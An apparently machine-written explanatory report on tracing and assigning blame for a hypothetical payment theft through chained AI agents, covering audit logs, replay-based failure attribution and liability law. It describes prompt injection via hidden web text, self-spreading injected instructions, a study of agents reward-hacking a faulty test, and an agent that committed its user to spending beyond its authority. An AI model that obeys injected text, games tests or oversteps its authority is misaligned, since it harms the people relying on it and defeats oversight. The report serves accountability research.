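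The draft also separates evidence that a record is authentic from evidence that it existed at a given time. Attestation can show that a record came from the software named in it, but it may not show when, because the server's owner might have set the clock back. A transparency log can show that the record existed by a certain time, but B could enter an invented record as easily as a true one. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore allow a record to have both kinds of evidence.

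### How a transparency log works

A transparency log lets its users detect later changes without having to download the whole log. The usual design works like this.

1. The log's software computes a hash of each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a new hash of each pair.
3. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left, called the root.
4. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it.

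With four records, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). Anyone with the record can compute h₃, hash it with h₄, hash the result with H(h₁, h₂), and check that the final hash matches the signed root.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the log can hold. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels of pairs, so a proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take 640 bytes, whereas a list of every record's hash would take about 34 million bytes. A log of about a billion records would need a proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

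B could attach such a proof and the signed root to its answer as a receipt. The log's operator can use a similar short proof to show that a newer root still covers all the old records in the same order. A dishonest operator might show different roots to the firm and to B, so users need to compare the roots they receive. For extra protection, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest entering records in several logs and checking that the logs agree.

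A log can't stop B from entering two versions of the same record, blaming C in one and a web page in the other. If the log contained only hashes, nobody would notice, and B could later produce whichever version suited it. The firm can prevent this by refusing any answer that arrives without a receipt, because the receipt ties B to one version before the money moves.

### The theft in four companies' records

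Suppose all four companies kept records with the same trace identifier, and the false account number came from hidden text on a web page. The combined records for 21 September would look like this.

| Time | Who recorded it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14:13:15 | The firm and B | The ordering agent asks B's agent for the supplier's details |
| 14:13:20 | B and C | B's agent calls C's tool, which returns the supplier's real account number |
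| 14:13:30 | B | B's agent reads three web pages, one of which contains the thief's account number |
| 14:13:52 | B and the firm | B's agent reports the thief's account number |
| 14:14:05 | The firm and D | The ordering agent authorises D's agent to pay |
| 14:14:08 | D | D's agent sends 200,000 euros to the thief |

An investigator can look for where the thief's account number first appears, which in this case is on a web page. If someone had tampered with C's tool, the number would have appeared ten seconds earlier, in both B's and C's records. If an impostor had sent the answer, the firm would have a record of receiving it but B would have no record of sending it, although B's record could also be missing because B deleted it.

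Two companies have records of most of the steps, but B's copies are the only evidence of what the web pages contained, unless someone else saved them. If B entered the hash of each page in the log as its agent read it, the firm would at least know that B didn't write the page after the theft to excuse itself.

Suppose C kept no records. B still has its copy of C's response, but B has an interest in what that copy shows. If the copy contains the thief's account number, the firm can't tell whether C's tool returned that number or B altered the copy. C may be innocent and unable to prove it, which is a good reason for C to keep records even if nobody requires it to.

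C's signature on the response would solve this problem, because B could not forge it. Without a signature, a log receipt from 14:13:21 would still help. It would show that the response existed before the theft, so B could not have forged it afterward to cover up carelessness. B could still have forged it in advance as part of a planned theft.

The firm would also lose information that only C had: which version of C's program was running, what the tool looked up, and whether other customers received the same false number. The firm would at least know that C's record was missing, since B's record of the call shows that C should have one.

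### What the draft leaves unsolved

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened. The best the firm can do is avoid such services. It could require B to use only tools that return a signed record with every answer, but this would probably exclude many free tools, perhaps including C's.

The design also fails if the operators of all the roles collude, because they can write a false history in which every record matches. Collusion among fewer of them could still mislead the firm. If B and C secretly had the same owner, their matching records of the call at 14:13:20 would be no stronger evidence than one company's word. The firm would still have reliable evidence of what B's agent told it, but not of how B's agent got the number.

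The draft also cannot ensure that the model behaves well. The records could show that B's agent read a page with hidden instructions and then reported the thief's account number. They would include the model's reasoning only if the model exposed it, and even then the reasoning might not reveal what caused the answer. Finding the cause takes further work, such as rerunning the model without the page.

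### Keeping the contents confidential

Complete records would contain the client's orders, the supplier's bank details and much of B's working method. Putting all of this in a shared log would help settle disputes but could expose confidential information. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose that the log contain only a hash of a conversation, while the text stays in a store with restricted access.

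A hash lets an investigator confirm that a copy is genuine, but not recover a lost original. If B deletes the web page, the hash proves only that B once had a file that produced it. A hash also does little to hide a short text, because an ordinary computer could compute the hash of every ten-digit account number within an hour and find the one that matches. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the hash, but then the investigator also needs that number to check a copy.

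Anyone who sees the same trace identifier in several places can also learn roughly how large a job is, which companies took part and in what order. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that people already use such traces to profile accounts and to scout systems before an attack.

One solution is to use a different identifier for each service. The firm might give B the identifier x71, and B might give C the identifier k20. C could not then discover that D had worked on the same order. But only B would know that x71 and k20 referred to the same order. If B lost that link or refused to reveal it, C would have to search its records by time and supplier, and might find several that fit.

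| Measure | What it hides | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| A hash in place of the content | What the agents read and wrote | The investigator must get the original from whoever kept it |
| Encryption for a chosen auditor | The content or the identifiers, from everyone else | The investigation depends on that auditor and its secret key |
| A different identifier for each service | That two services worked on the same job | The investigator needs the list that links the identifiers |
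| One code in place of the earlier delegation chain | Who took part before the job reached this company | Only the company that issued the code can say whom it stands for |

Even a log of hashes reveals when a company made an entry, so a rival might be able to estimate how many jobs B handles.

For a payment of 200,000 euros, the firm could reasonably ask B to deposit the original texts and the list of identifiers with an independent auditor. The auditor would keep them encrypted and open them only in a dispute. The companies should agree in advance who can ask the auditor to open them, because B may have little reason to cooperate after a theft.

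### Log formats and the proposed IETF group

The shared format closest to everyday use comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to monitor their software. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set common names for the details of agent operations, so that different monitoring programs can read them.

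The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If B used the old name and the firm the new one, a search for either name would miss the other party's records. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP tool calls. In June 2026 the project moved all these conventions into a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

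The conventions' common names make records easier to join. They help a company find faults in its own system, where nobody expects the log's owner to lie. The firm could use the conventions for the contents of its records, but because they don't make forgery harder, it would have to add signatures and a transparency log.

The IETF may eventually provide a standard that covers both. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made in May, for the IETF to hold a session that could lead to a working group. According to the request, existing logs, tracing systems and access controls each capture part of what happens but cannot connect those parts across companies. In an email to IETF members, the two proposers said they planned standards for the records and for passing identifiers between companies, and would leave auditing policies and compliance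 rules to others.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without publishing a reason on the request's page. It took up the idea again in November, when it gave AUDIT a session at its San Francisco meeting. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and allowed no presentations of particular solutions. The draft remains an individual proposal without formal standing, so an operator that wants these records today has to specify them in its contracts.

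### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it. These rules do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August.

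Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products regulated by EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system that orders office supplies is probably not high-risk, so even after 2027 the Act may not require the firm, B or C to log anything about the order.

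Where the Act's logging duty does apply, it is narrower than a dispute between companies requires. It doesn't require a shared trace identifier or an entry in a transparency log, so a company could comply and still have records that nobody else can match or verify.

Financial rules may help more. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the EU's payment services directive and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act as laws that require companies to be able to trace and audit transactions. D therefore probably has good records of the payment, but those records won't show how the thief's account number reached the ordering agent. That evidence is mainly in B's and C's systems, and either company might delete it in a routine clean-up. As soon as the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, the firm should ask both companies in writing to preserve everything they have for that day.

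## Working out which agent caused the harm

Even complete records show only what each agent received and sent, not which message caused the harm. Suppose that this time the thief's account number first appears in the response from C's tool. That isn't enough to blame C, because B's agent also read three web pages and might have reported the same number even if C's tool had returned the right one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished log. An investigator has to change the suspected cause and run the agents again.

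### From the payment back to its source

Researchers call this work failure attribution. The firm can do it in four stages.

1. Fix the harmful act. The description should be precise enough for a program to check, such as "D's agent sends the money for order 5512 to an account that isn't the supplier's". A vaguer one, such as "the order went wrong", would also cover runs where the payment was merely late.
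2. Walk back through the messages that fed it. D's agent followed the ordering agent's instruction, which repeated B's answer. B's model wrote that answer after reading the firm's request, B's standing instructions, C's response and three web pages.
3. Tag each piece of data with its origin, to get a list of suspects.
4. Replay the run with one suspect changed and everything else the same, and see whether the money still goes to the thief.

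Tracing the harm back through earlier steps matters because an agent often decides on a harmful act several steps before carrying it out. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A developer who blamed the step that issued the refund would miss the decision before it. Similarly, the firm would learn little by blaming D's agent, which paid the account named in its instructions.

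*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a design for collecting evidence from systems of agents. For the third stage, it uses software outside the agents to tag each piece of text as it arrives, and the agents cannot change the tags later. It also stores an agent's own explanation of what it did, but doesn't count that explanation as evidence of a cause.

Tags become less precise once a model has read the text. B's model read six pieces of text together, and any of them could have affected any word of its answer, so an accurate tag on that answer has to list all six. Sardianos and colleagues shorten the list by comparing wording and, where they have access to the model's internals, by estimating which text influenced the answer most. They use these methods only to choose what to replay. An account number is an unusually good clue, since a model is very unlikely to invent the thief's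 number, but it can't show which source the number came from if two sources contain it.

### Twenty runs with each version

For the replay, the companies restore their agents to the moment before C's response arrived. They supply recorded copies of everything else, so no real money moves, and let the agents continue. They do this 20 times with C's response as sent and 20 times with a clean one that contains the supplier's real account number.

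| C's response | Runs | Money goes to the thief | Likely range for the true rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sent | 20 | 18 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Clean | 20 | 1 (5%) | 1% to 24% |

This is a "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened without this one message. If C's response made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million such experiments. The firm can be confident that the false response made the theft far more likely, and that the money would probably have reached the supplier if the response had been clean.

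The one bad run with a clean response is worth examining closely, because the model almost certainly did not invent the thief's number and so the agents must have got it from another source, perhaps a web page. If so, the thief may have planted it in two places, or C's database may have copied it from the page. The logs of the two safe runs with the false response may also show that an agent detected the changed account, a check the firm could make permanent.

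The replay doesn't show who put the false number in C's response. It could have been a thief, someone at C, or, if only B kept a copy of the response, B itself. The replay also doesn't show that the response was the only cause. If the companies ran the false response another 20 times but allowed D's agent to pay only the account on file, the thief would get nothing, so by the same test the firm's loose permission was also a cause.

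Using a replay to work out which agent caused the harm assumes that the replay resembles the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The test system used a fixed script instead of a language model, so these figures don't show how often replays of real agents differ from the original run. Still, an investigator should compare an unchanged replay with the original log, not just with other replays.

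The firm can't run B's agent, so B or an independent auditor would have to. The companies could also split the work. If B's agent passes on the false number in 19 of 20 runs, and the firm's and D's agents then pay it in 19 of 20, the combined rate is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), as long as B's answers are worded in much the same way. If a model is rented, its provider may have changed it since the theft. Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim if nobody can reproduce the model's behaviour.

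### Where the "but for" test breaks

Suppose C's response and a web page both contained the thief's number, and either alone would have been enough to cause the theft. If only one is cleaned, the theft still happens, so testing them separately implicates neither. Cleaning both at once avoids this problem. If the money then goes to the supplier, the two messages together caused the theft.

A backup source can mislead the investigator in a similar way. Suppose B's agent looks at web pages only when C's tool returns nothing. If the investigator deletes C's response in the replay, the agent reads a page with the thief's number instead, and the money is stolen anyway. To see the effect of C's response, the investigator also keeps the agent from reading that page, because the agent didn't read it in the original run.

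A hostile developer could exploit this weakness deliberately. Sardianos and colleagues call it attribution laundering when someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them makes no difference. To detect it, they compare removing all the agents with removing them one at a time:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

Here v is how much the probability of harm falls when the investigator removes a given set of agents. If two agents both send the false number and either is enough, the theft is prevented only by removing both, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. In a chain of three agents that are all necessary, ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. A value near 1 means the harm came from the combination. It doesn't prove intent, because an honest company that runs spare agents for reliability would get the same result. Sardianos and colleagues have not yet tested the measure against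 cases with known causes.

Two messages can also be harmless separately but harmful together, like a record from C with a blank account field and the web page that B's agent uses to fill it in. Correcting either one prevents the theft, so each appears fully responsible and the shares add up to 200%. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages each fault's effect over every order in which the faults could occur. Whichever fault comes second causes the theft, so each gets half. Shah has checked the method only on artificial examples of this kind. In one with two such steps, Shah's program gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91.

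A single replay is also unreliable because it may succeed by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, and 27.7% of the new attempts succeeded. Someone who changed one message and replayed once could easily mistake a chance success for evidence that the message had caused the failure. The 20 runs with C's original response guard against this mistake.

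Rerunning the system from an earlier step also reruns every later step, and any of those may turn out differently, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome.

### How well language models find the faulty step

Replaying every message in a long log takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the fault by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, though they sometimes disagreed. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was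 right 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer.

Later methods do better. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), Xia, Gao and colleagues have several model "evaluators" review a model's first guess, then use the comments to train that model. *ASCon* (2026) combines information about each step with information about each agent's overall behaviour. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also measured how well GPT-4o, an older model, does when it simply reads the whole log.

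| Source | Test data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Who&When, best method for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | Who&When, runs of hand-built systems, GPT-4o | 59.77% | 6.90% |
| Xia and colleagues | Who&When, runs of automatically built systems | 69.05% | 38.10% |
| *ASCon* | Its own main test data | 81.58% | 63.90% |

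These rows use different data, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Xia and colleagues' percentages suggest a test set of only 42 failures. But in every row the agent is easier to identify than the step. GPT-4o's results in particular mean it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, which would be a poor basis for a claim against B.

High scores can also come from shortcuts. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. The same rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. Only 66 of their 596 failures had such a step, because in most of the others the agent had given up.

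*Who&When Pro* avoids relying on annotators by creating each of its 12,326 failures from a successful run with one inserted error. But models can learn to detect the insertion. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models trained on one part of that data scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added text to hide a break in the agent's reasoning that revealed the insertion.

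Some low scores may understate the models' ability, since a failure can have several reasonable explanations. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to benchmarks that accept only one answer.

Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by scoring repairs. A model reads a failed run in a simulated shop's back office and replaces one action, and the original agent then continues from there. Across 62 failures, the top-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than an unchanged replay. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and no model could repair five of the failures. On average, two models chose the same step only 62% of the time. An investigator could reasonably use several models to suggest suspect steps, then test them by replay.

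Most of this evidence concerns honest mistakes. Xia and colleagues exclude attacks, and found that two methods for tracing planted documents named the right agent in fewer than 34% of the accidental failures they studied. Methods built for accidents may do just as badly on attacks, especially if a hostile agent writes its messages to shift suspicion. Xia and colleagues also found that models tend to attribute failures to agents that act late in the process, where earlier mistakes become visible. In the invented case, that bias would help the thief by directing suspicion to the ordering agent or D's agent.

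Asking the agents themselves has a related weakness. In Dellibarda Varela's *POIROT* (2026), agents that voted privately on which agent was at fault did better than a single outside model. But when they shared their views, they converged on one agent, often the wrong one. The four companies should probably write down their findings before they see one another's.

### Learning from a teammate's cheat

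An agent can also cause others to misbehave without sending them false information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

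An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that they could see in the record how to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

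Every task was a programming problem, and most agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters a lot.

It is still hard to say who caused a particular cheat. In one controlled comparison, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. About 44 of every 96 cheats would therefore have happened anyway, assuming that seeing the accepted cheat didn't stop any agents from cheating, and nobody can tell which ones. The automatic check that accepted the first cheat was also a cause. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%.

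Similarly, if one of the purchasing firm's agents skipped the phone call about changed bank details and the shared record marked the order "completed", other agents might skip the call too. After a theft, the firm should therefore also look for the same shortcut in earlier orders that went well.

### Instructions that spread between agents

Prompt injection can spread more directly if the hidden text includes an instruction for each agent to repeat the text in its output. The next agent then receives it from a known sender. An agent may also save the text in its memory, where it can affect an unrelated job weeks later.

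Whether the instructions keep spreading depends on how many agents read each copy and how often they obey. If six others read each affected agent's output and one in ten obeys, each affected agent leads to an average of 0.6 new cases and the spread dies out. If one in four obeys, the average is 1.5 and the spread grows.

Signatures and hashes don't help much, because agents reword what they pass on. Origin tags are more useful if every company passes them on, since an investigator can follow them back to where the text first entered. Sardianos and colleagues also propose an alarm for when an agent saves untrusted text to memory without a recorded check. But they cite evidence that text labeled as untrusted still influences agents, so tags help more with investigating harm than with preventing it.

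The result of the "but for" test depends on how the agents are connected. In a single line, removing any agent stops the instructions, so every agent that passed them on is a cause of the harm. In a network with many routes, removing one agent may not prevent the harm, but removing the original text does.

### The source, the agent that obeyed, or the operator

The person who planted the false number, the agent that repeated it and the operator that connected the agents can all be causes of the same theft. The firm can use a replay to test whether each one was a cause, but the result doesn't settle who was at fault.

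| Possible cause | Replay that tests it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The false number in C's response | Replace it with the real one | Who put it there, and whether C protected its tool properly |
| B's agent, which repeated the number | Give the same input to B's previous model | Whether B should have used a safer model or checked the number |
| The firm's connection to D's agent | Allow payment only to the account on file | Whether a careful firm would already have done this |

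Sardianos and colleagues distinguish causing a harm from being accountable for it. They base accountability on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it. They would also require matching evidence from independent companies before anyone names a person or company as accountable. If only B runs the replay, using its own copy of C's response, the result would not meet that requirement.

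Legal liability can depend on more than which agent caused the harm. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that under US law a company may be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. In some relationships, it may also be liable for what the agent does, even if the company took care. The firm might therefore owe its client a refund even if every replay pointed to C as the cause.

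## Who can be sued when a hostile agent causes harm

The client can sue the thief for fraud, but only if somebody finds the thief. Otherwise, the client needs a claim against one of the known companies, because the agents have no legal personality.

The rules differ between countries. Two official documents from 2026 show how common-law courts might approach the case, though neither is binding. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the discussions of more than 20 lawyers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers only harm that the defendant did not cause deliberately, so it applies to the companies that let the thief in but not to the thief.

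| Ground | What the client must prove | Whom it can probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach, and an expectable loss that the breach caused | The purchasing firm |
| Agency law | That a person or company acted for the defendant, within the job it had been given | The firm, for its own employees' mistakes |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take care, and a foreseeable loss that the failure caused | The firm, and possibly B |
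| Product liability under the new EU rules | A defect, damage of a listed kind, and a causal link | Nobody |

### Contract with the purchasing firm

The client's best claim is probably under its contract with the firm, because the client doesn't have to prove which agent failed. If the firm promised to pay the supplier, it broke that promise when the money went to someone else. The firm can't defend itself by blaming B, C or a criminal unless the contract makes an exception for them.

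If the firm promised only to take reasonable care, the client must also show that the firm was careless. If no one broke a promise or was at fault, whoever suffered the loss generally bears it, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of the UK statement.

The contract may also contain a disclaimer, for example one stating that agents sometimes act unexpectedly and that the client accepts the risk. Members of IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain used such a clause, the end user would bear all the risk. Singapore and English law both limit these clauses but usually protect businesses less than consumers, so the client should check the contract for such a clause before signing.

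The client can't enforce the firm's contracts with B and D, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can. If B promised the firm that it would check its tools, only the firm can sue B for breaking that promise.

The firm might try to undo the payment by arguing that its instruction to D was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to make trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer of the other side's software knew when writing it, found that the programmer had not known of such a mistake, and held the exchange to the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error.

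The firm would probably lose under either approach. D's programmers knew nothing about the thief, and an order for 200,000 euros to a plausible account would have looked normal to a reasonable person. But the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and IMDA treats it as an open question whether courts would reason the same way about agents that use language models.

### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that another, the principal, has authorised to act for it. Software can't be an agent in this sense. Enyo Law reports the UK Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable (liable for another's wrong) for an AI system itself. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI at work, so if someone at the firm had switched off a payment check, the firm would probably be liable.

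The firm is a company, so it can be the client's agent in the legal sense. If the client authorised it to pay only the supplier, paying a thief went beyond its authority, which supports the contract claim.

B is a company too, but the firm is unlikely to be vicariously liable for B's carelessness. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that the American test depends on control. An employer that controls how the work is done is liable for an employee's wrongs within the job, while a customer that specifies only the result is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods. The firm asked B for a supplier's details and left the method to B, so B was a contractor.

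Some duties remain with a company even when it hires someone else to do the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the UK Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's AI to diagnose patients. The trust could be liable for a fault in the AI even after taking every reasonable step. A purchasing firm probably owes a business client no such duty unless their contract creates one.

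Disputes about an agent's authority have already arisen. Yao cites a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he paid almost 4,000 euros to attend. Someone in his position could argue that he had authorised the agent to find contacts but not to spend that much. The organisers could reply that they had no way of knowing about that limit.

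### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, so in principle the client could sue any of the companies. The client would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable type of loss.

Establishing a duty of care is the main obstacle because the client lost only money. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that a claim for purely financial loss requires a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore courts also consider whether the parties' contracts already divide the risk between them, and may find no duty if they do.

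| Defendant | Did it owe the client a duty? | What it may have done wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing firm | Probably, since it agreed to handle the client's money | Paid a new account without phoning the supplier |
| B | Doubtful, since it worked for the firm and may not have known of the client | Let its agent rely on an unchecked tool and unknown web pages |
| C | Unlikely, since it had no dealings with the client | Left its tool open to tampering |
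| D | Doubtful, since it took its instructions from the firm | Accepted a new account without question |
| B's model provider | Unlikely, since its model has countless uses | Trained a model that obeys hidden instructions |

The client could probably show that the firm was careless. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they use AI without checking that it suits the task, or without human oversight of its outputs. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, mentions the American Learned Hand test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. If a 10-euro phone call reliably exposes a false account, it is worth making before a 200,000-euro payment whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 20,000.

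B's false message could support a claim for negligent misstatement. According to Yao, American law requires that a business carelessly supplied false information for someone's guidance, and that the person justifiably relied on it and lost money. The firm is better placed than the client to bring this claim because B sent the message to the firm. But B would argue that relying on new bank details without a phone call was not justifiable.

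In England the firm would also have to show that B made the statement. A court is likely to accept this if B presented its agent as speaking with B's authority, and B's signature on the message would help the firm's case. A clear notice that nobody had reviewed the agent's answers would help B's defence. Enyo Law notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf.

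Claimants may be able to prove causation with replays like those described earlier, since the UK Taskforce accepts that simulations with different inputs or safeguards can be evidence. A court may also give them some benefit of the doubt if the defendant failed to keep records.

Replays may still be inconclusive. If a filter for hidden instructions would have prevented the theft in only 30 of 100 replays, a claim that B should have installed one would normally fail, because the theft would probably have happened anyway. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases, which multiplies the loss by the chance that proper care would have prevented it. Here the claimant would receive 60,000 euros (200,000 × 0.3). This seems fairer than awarding nothing, but a claimant can't assume that a court would extend the rule to AI.

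Some members of IMDA's group pointed out that under negligence law, the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the way it happens. Any company that helps to make payments can foresee that money may go to the wrong account, so it matters less that nobody foresaw exactly how the theft would happen.

### When an outsider committed the crime

A careless company can argue that the thief caused the loss. The UK Taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some people commit crimes with knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, and where the company could and should have prevented the misuse.

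The Taskforce takes almost the opposite view when an AI acting autonomously causes harm. It considers the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable unless that kind of act was unforeseeable.

If a web page misled B's agent, the theft was partly misuse and partly an autonomous act, because a criminal wrote the hidden text but B's agent followed it without anyone at B knowing. The knife comparison fits poorly because the thief never had B's product, and the trick worked only because the agent accepted instructions from a stranger's web page. B could hardly call such a common attack unforeseeable. It could fairly say that nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hidden instruction, but it would still have to explain why its agent reported an account number from an unknown page without a warning.

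The firm has an even weaker excuse, because companies phone suppliers about new bank details to prevent this very crime. The duty to take care would have very little effect if fraud excused a company's failure to guard against it.

If someone broke into C's tool, the client could argue that C had created a "source of danger" by leaving it unprotected. The UK Taskforce considers liability on this basis "not impossible" for a company in the AI supply chain but expects such cases to be rare. C would also be far less likely than a knife manufacturer to know who might be hurt.

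If C built the tool to steal, it would be liable for deceit, which requires a defendant to have made a statement knowing it was false, or not caring whether it was true, and intending someone to believe it. B would not be liable for deceit if C had fooled B as well. If one of C's employees had altered the tool for private gain, C might escape vicarious liability under the American rule, which generally ends an employer's liability when an employee abandons the job for personal purposes. C could still be liable for its own carelessness in giving that employee access.

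### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products that reach the market, or first go into use, after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but an older agent may come under the new ones if an update or its continued learning changes it substantially.

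Software counts as a product even when customers use it only over the internet, so the Directive can cover both B's agent and C's tool. Information does not count as a product, so if C's program worked properly but its database contained a false account number, C could argue that the information was wrong but the product was not defective.

The business client cannot recover its loss under the Directive. Only natural persons (human beings) can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The client is a company, and its loss is pure economic loss, which the Directive leaves to other areas of law. A consumer who lost the same sum to the same thief could not recover it under the Directive either.

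### A consumer's deleted files

The result is very different if someone loses personal data. Suppose a consumer starts using a new version of B's agent in 2027 to organise files at home. The agent calls C's tool, which a criminal has altered, and the tool deletes the consumer's family photographs.

The consumer can claim the cost of recovering the photographs, but probably has no legal loss if a free backup exists. Compensation for distress depends on national law. The consumer can't claim for files used for work, even if they were partly private, but a laptop for both work and personal use would be covered if the tool damaged it.

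The consumer can sue B as the manufacturer of the agent and C as the manufacturer of a defective component, and can recover the full amount from either. A company that sells B's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the consumer can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if it fails to promptly identify a responsible company in the EU. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that appears to supply the product itself.

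If C is a hobbyist who gives away open-source software outside any business, the Directive exempts C. B is still liable if it built C's software into a commercial product.

B's liability for C's tool is harder to establish if the agent chose the tool while running. A manufacturer is responsible for a component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. Making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid a component does not count as permission. B would argue that it only made the connection possible. The consumer would reply that B integrated the tool because B's own product made the connection. The Directive doesn't mention agents that pick their own components, so courts will have to decide.

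The consumer could avoid this question by arguing that B's agent was itself defective because it let an unchecked tool delete files. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A warning in B's terms that agents can make mistakes would not be enough to make an unsafe agent safe.

### Evidence and presumptions

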